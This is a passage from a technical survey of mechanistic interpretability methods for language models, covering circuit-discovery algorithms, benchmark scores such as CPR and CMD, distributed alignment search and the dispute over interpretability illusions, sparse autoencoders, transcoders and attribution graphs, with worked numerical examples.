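α × (value on the clean prompt) + (1 − α) × (value on the counterfactual prompt)

Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers to minimise

KL(full model, masked model) + λ × (sum of the α values)

The KL term penalises removing edges that affect the output, while the λ term penalises keeping edges. With λ = 0.001, an edge is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the divergence by more than about 0.001. After training, the researcher keeps the edges with the highest values. Mueller and colleagues used a version called uniform gradient sampling, which randomly varies the edges whose importance is still uncertain during training. It needed so much memory that they could not run it on their larger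 models, even with one example at a time on an 80-gigabyte processor.

All these methods run a new search for every behaviour. Khadka instead used reinforcement learning to train one network to remove edges from GPT-2 small across 12 tasks, all variants of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion. After brief extra training on each of seven new tasks, the trained network returned circuits of 290 to 700 edges. They scored between 0.89 and 0.995, where 0 means no better than removing every edge and 1 means a perfect match to the full model's output. Khadka acknowledges that the method does not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or compute. It also starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest, so it can never recover an edge ranked lower.

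### Models built around a known circuit

Published circuits are a poor standard for judging a search method because they have faults themselves. If a method finds an edge that the published IOI circuit lacks, the method may be wrong, or the published circuit may be incomplete. Models compiled with Tracr have known circuits, but gradient descent is unlikely to produce weights as tidy as a compiler's, so a method could do well on compiled models and badly on trained ones.

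The models in InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, learn by gradient descent, but their training also steers them towards a chosen circuit. Besides rewarding right answers, the training swaps components' activations between inputs. Swapping a component in the circuit must change the output as it would in the intended algorithm, while swapping one outside the circuit must leave the output the same.

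Mueller and colleagues trained a model this way to carry out a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The model has six layers with four heads each, and its vectors have 64 numbers, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Since they know which edges belong to the circuit, they can report each method's AUROC for ranking those edges above the others.

### Scoring circuits of every size

For ordinary models, where nobody knows the right edges, Mueller and colleagues fall back on faithfulness. A method's result depends on how many edges the researcher chooses to keep, so they build circuits from each method's scores at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. For each circuit they calculate *f*, the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers, after subtracting the score of a model with everything ablated. They then combine the ten results into two scores, where *k* is the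 proportion of edges kept:

CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(C_k) d*k*

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(C_k)| d*k*

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the full model. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the full model does. This raises CPR, but it also raises CMD because the circuit no longer matches the model. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR, which favours edges that help, and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

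The CMD calculation joins the results for neighbouring circuit sizes with straight lines. If every circuit with up to half the edges recovers nothing, the CMD is 0.75, made up of 0.5 for that half and 0.25 for the line from 50% to 100% of the edges. Random edges scored exactly 0.75 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so even a random half of the model's edges recovers almost nothing.

The table gives the main results. The first two columns of scores are for IOI in GPT-2 small, and the last is for the model with the known circuit.

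| Method | CMD (0 is best) | CPR (higher is better) | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.28 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
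| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

(Information flow routes keep an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, with no intervention at all.)

EAP-IG with moving inputs did best on average across models and tasks. Exact patching was surprisingly inconsistent. It had the best (lowest) CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where its faster approximation, EAP, scored 0.15. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing them together.

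IOI is also an easy case. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best CMD was 0.01 on IOI but 0.18 on the harder set of school science questions. Zhang and Wang's five-step correction beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both scores in five of the six model and task combinations they tested. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.025, compared with 0.035 for EAP in the same tests.

### The 2025 shared task

An open competition used the same benchmark to see whether other researchers could do better. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. (A separate track covered the search for particular variables in a model's activations.)

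Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. Their best version averaged the scores from EAP, both kinds of EAP-IG, and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG but changed how they selected edges from its scores. Some edges have a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others, so they repeatedly resampled the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They also set aside a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and used an optimisation program to select the rest. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output.

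The table compares the teams on IOI, using the private test set that participants could not see.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CMD | GPT-2 small: CPR | Qwen2.5-0.5B: CMD | Qwen2.5-0.5B: CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.73 |
| Combined methods | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
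| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Combining methods clearly raised CPR. CMD had little room to improve, since existing methods already scored close to 0, the best score. Arad and colleagues describe all the submissions as better than or comparable to the strongest baselines. That is too generous, because scoring whole paths was little better than chance on Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the improved edge selection had a CMD of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

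Their comparison also seems to mix two test sets. The submissions were scored on the private set, but the baseline figures are those Mueller and colleagues give for the public one. Improved edge selection appears to raise CPR on GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 1.89 against the public baseline, but there is no gain against the private figures in the table above. Arad and colleagues said the leaderboard would stay open to new submissions.

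### Close outputs from the wrong edges

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best methods come very close to a perfect CMD, but on the model with the known circuit, EAP, EAP-IG and the learned mask have AUROCs of only 0.71 to 0.81. A graph with six layers of four heads has about 1,100 edges, counted the same way as in GPT-2 small. With an AUROC of 0.75, the average circuit edge would rank below about a quarter of the edges outside the circuit, or roughly 270. A researcher who took the top 20 edges as the circuit could easily be wrong about most of them.

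A method can have a good CMD despite such errors partly because CMD gives very little weight to small circuits. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards. Its CMD would be 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.035, about the same as EAP's. In GPT-2 small, 2% is 650 edges, so the method could fail completely at every size small enough for a person to study.

CMD also favours methods that ablate edges the same way the test does, by replacing them with counterfactual values. EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when its search used counterfactual values and 0.29 when it used means. On the known circuit, means did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73), so the large difference in CMD may reflect how well the search matched the test rather than how many of the right edges it found.

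The size of the gap is uncertain because the two scores come from different models. A method might find the right edges in GPT-2 small and miss them in a tiny model with an artificial training process. Small differences in AUROC may also be chance, since random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5. However, exact patching had the lowest CMD on GPT-2 small but scored 0.28 at picking out the edges of the known circuit, which is worse than random. That result is hard to dismiss as noise, because noise should pull a score towards 0.5.

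Mueller and colleagues report only AUROC on the known-circuit model. Calculating CMD there as well would show how often a circuit matches the output with the wrong edges. Arad and colleagues give no AUROC for any of the shared task submissions, so nobody has shown that the combined methods' higher CPR comes from finding more of the right edges.

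## Searching for a direction instead of a whole component

Automatic searches keep or remove whole connections, so they can't separate two signals that travel along the same connection. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads send name and position signals along the same connections, and Wang and colleagues needed specially altered prompts to tell the two apart. Another approach is to find the direction in activation space that carries one signal and patch only that direction.

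A single neuron often doesn't isolate a variable, because a model can spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Suppose two neurons have activations *p* + *t* and *p* − *t*, where *p* is +1 if the recipient's name comes first and −1 if it comes second, and *t* is +1 for the past tense and −1 for the present. The prompt that receives the patch, called the base, has the recipient first and is in the past tense. The prompt that supplies the patch, called the source, has the recipient second and is in the present tense.

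| Patch | Activations | Recipient's position | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | First | Past |
| First neuron | (−2, 0) | Second | Present |
| Second neuron | (2, 0) | First | Past |
| Both neurons | (−2, 0) | Second | Present |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −2) | Second | Past |

Only the last patch changes the position and leaves the tense alone. For a direction **v** of length 1, the formula is

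a_patched = a_base + (**v** · a_source − **v** · a_base) **v**

The patch replaces the amount of **v** in the base activation with the amount in the source activation. Everything perpendicular to **v** stays the same.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

To look for a direction, a researcher needs to specify which variable it should represent. Causal abstraction is a framework for making and testing such claims. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables and a map that assigns each variable to part of the network's activations. If the algorithm describes the network, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network.

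A standard test is to decide, given four items, whether the left pair match if and only if the right pair match. One possible algorithm checks the left pair, then the right pair, then compares the two results. The table shows what happens when the result for the left pair is replaced with the result from another input.

| Input | Left pair equal? | Right pair equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
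| Source: D, E, F, F | No | Yes | No |
| Base, with the source's result for the left pair | No | No | Yes |

Both inputs have the answer "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. A patch that only copied the source's answer would give "no" and fail this test. Causal scrubbing mostly checks that swaps preserve the behaviour, whereas an interchange intervention like this one can test for a specific new answer.

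Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the patched network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. An IIA of 100% means that the network's output matched the algorithm's on every swap tested. The score doesn't cover variables or inputs the researcher left out.

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. DAS learns the map by gradient descent. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark compares it with sparse autoencoders, which, unlike DAS, don't need a proposed variable. To use DAS, the researcher chooses a layer, a token position and a number of directions *k*, and then repeats four steps.

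1. Run the network on a source input and store the activation.
2. Run it on a base input, patch the activation along the current directions, and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Work out the algorithm's answer *y* after the same swap, and compute the loss −log *p*(*y*), where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the patched network gives to that answer.
4. Adjust the directions to lower the loss, keeping them perpendicular to each other and leaving the network's weights unchanged.

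With the *k* directions as the columns of a matrix V, the patch is

a_patched = a_base + VVᵀ(a_source − a_base)

The total loss, called cross-entropy, is the sum of −log *p*(*y*) over all the training pairs. After training, the researcher measures IIA on new pairs. The loss depends only on the final answer, so DAS can select any direction that produces that answer, including one the network doesn't normally use.

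### A route that the network never uses

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a tiny network to show how this can happen. The network takes a number *x*, sets its three hidden units to (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs their sum, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The output is 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*, so the network copies its input through the third unit. The table shows the effect of patching from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1.

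| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the third unit, although the third unit still holds the base value. The first unit differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, and Makelov and colleagues call this kind of direction disconnected. The second unit would affect the output but is always 0 without patching, which they call dormant. The amount the patch adds along the combined direction depends on the disconnected unit, and adding it also moves the dormant unit from 0 to 2. The dormant unit has an output weight of 2, so the output rises by the missing 4.

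Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send the position signal to the name movers in layers 9 and 10. The MLP of layer 8 lies between them and contributes little to the IOI task. They used DAS to find one direction for the signal in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order, so it should make the model choose the wrong name.

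| What they patched at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

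A fall of 100% means the model favours neither name on average. Patching one direction in the MLP activation removed almost half of the model's preference for the right name, even though patching the whole activation slightly increased that preference.

The third row is their main test for a false route. The MLP converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on its output. If the model really uses the learned direction, removing the disconnected part, which lies in those dimensions, should weaken the effect only slightly. Instead, it removed most of the effect. The disconnected part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the remaining part did, as in the tiny network. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices,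 so finding such a direction is not evidence that training gave the layer a role in the task.

The residual direction did much better. Every part of the residual stream is connected to some later component, so the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the name movers' queries. This made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. The researchers recommend running DAS on the residual stream, where no earlier signal at that position can bypass the patch, and checking more than the final answer.

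### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They say that an IIA of 4.2% is a failure to find anything, not a misleading success. They also object to measuring the fall in the logit difference, because it can fall by about half without changing the answer, as it does when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

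That example has a logit difference close to zero, whereas GPT-2 small's average on this task was about 3.5. A 46.7% fall from that average is about 1.6, which cuts the odds of the right name over the wrong one by a factor of about five. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the main test. In the tiny network, they split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit seems to fail the test even though the network uses it.

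The output is low because the remainder has a length of only 0.45, while the patching formula needs a direction of length 1. The remainder gives 5 when rescaled to that length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion worse, but rescaling removes it. However, the false direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and both directions leave the same remainder. The test therefore can't distinguish between the two directions here. It is more informative for the MLP in GPT-2, where up to 768 dimensions affect the output and different directions leave different remainders.

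The underlying disagreement is about what counts as part of a mechanism. Wu and colleagues suggest reading the tiny network as computing *x* − *x* + *x*, where two copies cancel and the third remains. On this view, the patch reveals real structure by changing one of the cancelling copies. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between true and false directions is artificial in the tiny network, where rotating the hidden units would swap their roles. But they think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in a language model. They expect almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream to contain a direction like the one patched, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the mechanism.

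The two groups agree on where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, the IIA for the position signal was about 11% in the residual stream entering layer 8, 48% in that layer's attention output, and 70% in the residual stream afterwards. It was 4% in the MLP's neurons. No single head in layer 8 gave an IIA above 0%, which suggests that the signal is spread across several heads. Patching the MLP direction changes the output, but neither group shows that the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts.

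Makelov and colleagues also trained directions that made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained on only one pair of facts. It may have learned only to produce the source's answer, in which case it would probably fail on other facts.

### When part of an activation does more than the whole

In the IOI results, copying only the learned direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference more than copying the entire stream did (140.7% against 123.6%). This is odd because the entire stream includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this happens often and that most of the excess comes from the training objective.

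Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let **w** be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. For small changes, patching along a direction **d** of length 1 has the effect

effect(**d**) ≈ (**w** · **d**)(**d** · Δ)

If a set of perpendicular directions spans the whole activation space, their effects add up to **w** · Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign. In the tiny network, Δ = (4, 0, 4) and **w** = (0, 2, 1), and the formula is exact because the network is linear.

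| Direction | **w** · **d** | **d** · Δ | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 2.83 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −1.41 | 2.83 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 4 | +4 |
| Whole activation | – | – | +4 |

These are the three terms of *x* − *x* + *x*. A different direction, halfway between **w** and Δ, has the largest possible effect:

½(**w** · Δ + |**w**||Δ|) = ½(4 + 12.6) = 8.3

Patching along this direction raises the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source input was only 5 and the network only copies its input. A search for a direction that gives an output of 5 would not favour this one, but a search for the direction that gives the largest output would. The cross-entropy loss in DAS is closer to the second kind of search. If copying the whole activation gives the desired answer a probability of 0.7, the loss is still lower for a direction that raises it to 0.9.

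To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective and kept the same random starting directions. They used 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and a pool of 90 tasks. They first patched the final layer's output at the last token, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt (the total effect). The directions that DAS learned with cross-entropy had more than the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When the objective was to minimize the squared difference from the total effect, the learned directions typically had an effect within 3% of it.

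How far a direction's effect can exceed the whole component's depends on the angle θ between **w** and the average Δ. When all the prompts in a task share the same two answers, the largest effect of any one direction is about ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole component. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of 3.3. The formula's predictions, made before any direction was trained, were typically within 2 to 6% of the largest effect found.

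Tests earlier in the network covered 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. At about 90% of them, the direction DAS learned had a clearly larger effect than copying the whole activation. Training with a squared-error loss did not prevent this when the target was the prompt's total effect, because most locations carry only part of that effect. When the target was the effect of copying the whole activation at the same location, the learned direction's effect came close to it, so the choice of target matters more than the type of loss.

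At 4,300 locations, DAS had an effect even though copying the whole activation had no clear effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total. Much of the excess of DAS's effect over that of copying the whole activation arises through attention, because a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched position. Fixing the attention weights at their values in the base run removed 58% of this excess across all locations.

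The formula is less reliable at these earlier layers. At 4,894 locations, at least one trained direction exceeded the formula's predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison with the whole activation is still valid because it uses two measured effects, not the formula. Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a three-step check.

1. Copy the whole activation at the same location and measure the effect. Also measure what the location adds when patched together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger result.
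2. Divide the direction's effect by this figure. If the ratio is clearly above 1, treat the excess as a product of the training objective, not as stronger evidence about the location.
3. If copying the whole activation has no clear effect but the direction does, don't take the direction as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the direction patch with attention weights fixed. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged the sentiment of a film review. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the learned direction produced 86% of the total effect, while patching the whole activation produced 10%. With attention fixed, the direction's effect fell to 9%. The check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts and no training.

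The check also affects how to read method rankings. CausalGym, a benchmark with 29 tasks, ranks methods by the size of their effects. DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation, but this doesn't show that DAS isolates the variable better.

Passing the check also doesn't show that a direction is the right one. In the tiny network, the false direction has the same effect as copying all three hidden units, so its ratio is 1. The check would catch it only if the researcher compared it with copying just the first two units, which has no effect. Conversely, the residual direction for IOI has a ratio of 1.14 but passed the other tests that Makelov and colleagues ran. The ratio measures whether an effect is too large, so researchers still need those other tests to find out whether the model uses the direction.

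### How much freedom to give the map

DAS looks for linear directions, but the general definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps from activations to variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that some activation at each layer can produce each possible answer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

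The first two assumptions show why so much freedom is a problem. If every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation and assign the variable the value it has in the algorithm for that input. After a swap, the reverse map can produce an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer, so the researcher credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

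The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether training could find one. They replaced the linear map in DAS with a reversible neural network and applied it to Pythia models on IOI. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. A linear map came close to this only in the fully trained model.

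Non-linear maps could also match the algorithm to the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. The match was better before those models were trained than afterwards. Sutter and colleagues measured IIA on pairs they hadn't used to train the maps, so testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't prevent the problem.

A more flexible map can also change which layers seem to contain a variable. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of items, IIA for the results of both comparisons fell sharply at the third layer with a linear map, but was close to perfect at every layer with a non-linear map. IIA for an algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50% with every map, but Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear map still being too small. Méloux and colleagues found a separate problem, in which several algorithms match the same network.

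Requiring the map to be linear makes the claim meaningful again, because a linear search can fail, as it did on the untrained Pythia model. The researcher has to set this limit before the search, since relaxing it until IIA is high would make the claim meaningless again. The limit is justified only if the model stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored non-linearly. A failed linear search therefore doesn't prove that a variable is absent.

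A linear map can still give a false result. The unused route in the tiny network is a single straight direction, as is each direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested inside language models. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model can show how much the search achieves without anything the model learned. Copying the whole activation shows how much of the effect the trained model itself produces at that location.

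## Graphs built from learned features and neurons

DAS can only find a direction for a variable that the researcher has already proposed. When nobody has a theory of the behaviour, researchers can instead train a second network to split the model's activations into thousands of candidate directions, then trace how those directions affect each other and the output.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

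A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector *x* as a sum of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. It computes the features' activations as *f* = ReLU(W_enc *x* + b_enc), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec *f* + b_dec. Training minimises |*x* − x̂|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ, which penalises inaccurate reconstructions and large or numerous feature activations. An SAE usually has more features than the vector has entries because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

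The penalty makes an SAE give up some accuracy for simplicity. Suppose an SAE has three features in a two-dimensional space, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no bias terms. It could rebuild the activation (1.3, 1.6) exactly from the first two directions, with a loss of 2.9λ. It could also use only the third, with an activation of 2, which gives (1.2, 1.6). This leaves an error of (0.1, 0), so the loss is 0.01 + 2λ. The approximation has the lower loss whenever λ is above about 0.011.

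A transcoder has a similar form, but it reads the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Each feature therefore has one vector that determines when it is active and another that it adds to the output. An SAE trained on the MLP's output can describe what the layer wrote, but not which part of the input led to it. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. Cross-layer transcoders can be much larger than the model they describe. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a set with 589,824 features that it trained for GPT-2 small. If each feature has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to, the set has about 3.4 billion parameters, more than 25 times as many as GPT-2 small.

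### Sparse feature circuits

In 2024 Marks and colleagues described a way to build circuits from SAE features instead of heads and layers. They write each activation as

*x* = x̂ + ε

where ε is the error, meaning whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Keeping ε in the sum leaves the model's output unchanged. Every feature becomes a node in the graph, and so does every error term. The researchers then estimate the effect of replacing each node's value with its value on a counterfactual prompt, and keep the nodes and connections whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. Arad and colleagues credit this work with the version of EAP-IG that moves activations.

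One of the tasks was subject–verb agreement. A circuit built from features could show that a feature for plural nouns raises the logit of "go" relative to "goes", whereas a circuit made of whole layers could show only the layer where this happens.

A small reconstruction error can still have a large effect. In the two-dimensional example, the error accounts for only about 0.2% of the activation's squared length. Suppose a later component responds to the activation's dot product with (20, −15). The reconstruction (1.2, 1.6) contributes 24 − 24 = 0 to that product and the error (0.1, 0) contributes 2, so the whole effect passes through the error node, which has no description.

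### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs in two papers in 2025. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes one finding from them. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Claude continued with a line ending in "rabbit", and the researchers found signs that it had selected possible rhymes at the line break, before writing the second line. Each graph covers one prompt and takes six steps to build and test.

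1. Replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
2. Freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values on this prompt.
3. Compute the linear effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the logits.
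4. Prune the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output.
5. Group the remaining features that seem to play the same role, and label each group.
6. Suppress or strengthen a group in the original model, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

Freezing attention makes the third step possible. Once the weights are fixed, the route from one feature to the next consists only of additions and multiplications by constants. If a source feature has activation *a* and output vector **d**, and the target has input vector **e**, the connection has the weight

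weight = *a* × (**e** · T**d**)

where T is the fixed matrix that carries a vector from the source to the target, including through attention heads. The weights into a target add up to its input before the ReLU. For example, a feature for Simba's uncle might receive +3 from a "Lion King" feature, +2 from a "killer" feature, +0.5 from an error term and −1.5 from constants, for a total of 4.

This total is exact on the original prompt, but the graph is less reliable for predicting the effect of a change. Removing the "Lion King" and "killer" features would lower the input by 5, to −1. The ReLU would then output 0, so the target's activation would fall by only 4. This is one reason the last step needs the original model.

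The error terms make the graph reproduce the model's output whether or not the features explain it. Without them, Anthropic's largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original model on only about half of a varied set of prompts. An error term can affect later features, but nothing in the graph explains the error term, so any path traced back to one ends there. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

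A graph with frozen attention treats the attention weights as constants, so it also leaves out how they were computed. On an IOI prompt, the graph could connect a feature at "Mary" to the logit of "Mary" through the name mover heads. But those heads attend to "Mary" only because the S-inhibition heads have changed their queries. The graph would show how the model copies the name but omit most of how the model chose it.

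Strengthening a feature can show that it influences the model's output, but not that the model normally uses it. TIME describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude mentioned the bridge no matter how irrelevant it was. To test a graph, researchers also have to check the intermediate features, since an unrelated route could produce the same answer.

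### Do the features match the variables?

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has a separate track for methods that locate a variable inside an activation vector. The variable is the country, continent or language of a city in one task, and the carried 1 in two-digit addition in another. A method picks out the part of the vector that is supposed to hold the variable. The test then swaps that part between two prompts and measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

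The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets. For plain dimensions and SAE features, a learned mask selects what to swap. The last two rows come from the 2025 shared task.

| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Order of options | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| Plain dimensions | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) |
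| SAE features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) |
| DAS directions | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| DAS with a simple non-linearity | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | – | 53 (65) |
| DAS with an MLP | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 81 (94) | – |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS performs best and that SAE features are no better than plain dimensions. In these four cases, SAE features score 3 to 9 points lower on average. For the order of the options, even swapping the whole vector at its best layer does slightly better than using SAE features.

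DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the variable being tested. It can also find directions that the model doesn't normally use, so its lead in IIA may overstate how well it locates the variables. Neither point explains why SAE features scored lower than plain dimensions, since both used the same kind of mask.

Arad and colleagues produced both of the later methods. The simpler one passes the features through a tanh function, which squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. The other also passes them through an MLP during training. Arad and colleagues report significant gains over DAS across tasks and models, but the simpler method made no difference on the carried 1 and only matched DAS's average of 78% on the order of options in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They also warn that the more flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the language model, a problem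 Sutter and colleagues demonstrated on untrained models. The large gain on countries, from 58% to 70%, needs to be checked against an untrained model before it can be credited to the language model.

### Features in a model that has learned nothing

Researchers often score SAE features by whether a person or another model can describe the texts that activate them. To find out what these scores measure, they have trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. The usual summary scores were often similar for these SAEs and for SAEs trained on the activations of trained transformers, although some features from the trained transformers clearly reflected learned computation.

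One proposed explanation is that text already contains many overlapping patterns, which a random network largely preserves. For example, a random transformer still receives a different vector for each word, so an SAE could find a feature active only on "Tuesday". That feature would be easy to label even though the transformer had learned nothing about days of the week. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs in an explanation of a behaviour. An SAE trained on a randomised copy of the same model gives a baseline for the scores, as random MLP weights did for directions in GPT-2.

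### The case for using neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) argues that this was mostly a mistake. If neurons are interpretable, a graph can use the model's own units as its nodes. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of each neuron's output vector multiplied by its activation, plus any bias, so there is no reconstruction error.

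A neuron's "poles" are the positive and negative ends of its range. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata suggests that neurons extend to related concepts during training instead of collecting unrelated ones. For example, one neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata also now thinks that a famous neuron in an image classifier, which seemed to combine cat faces with the fronts of cars, detects a V-shaped contour.

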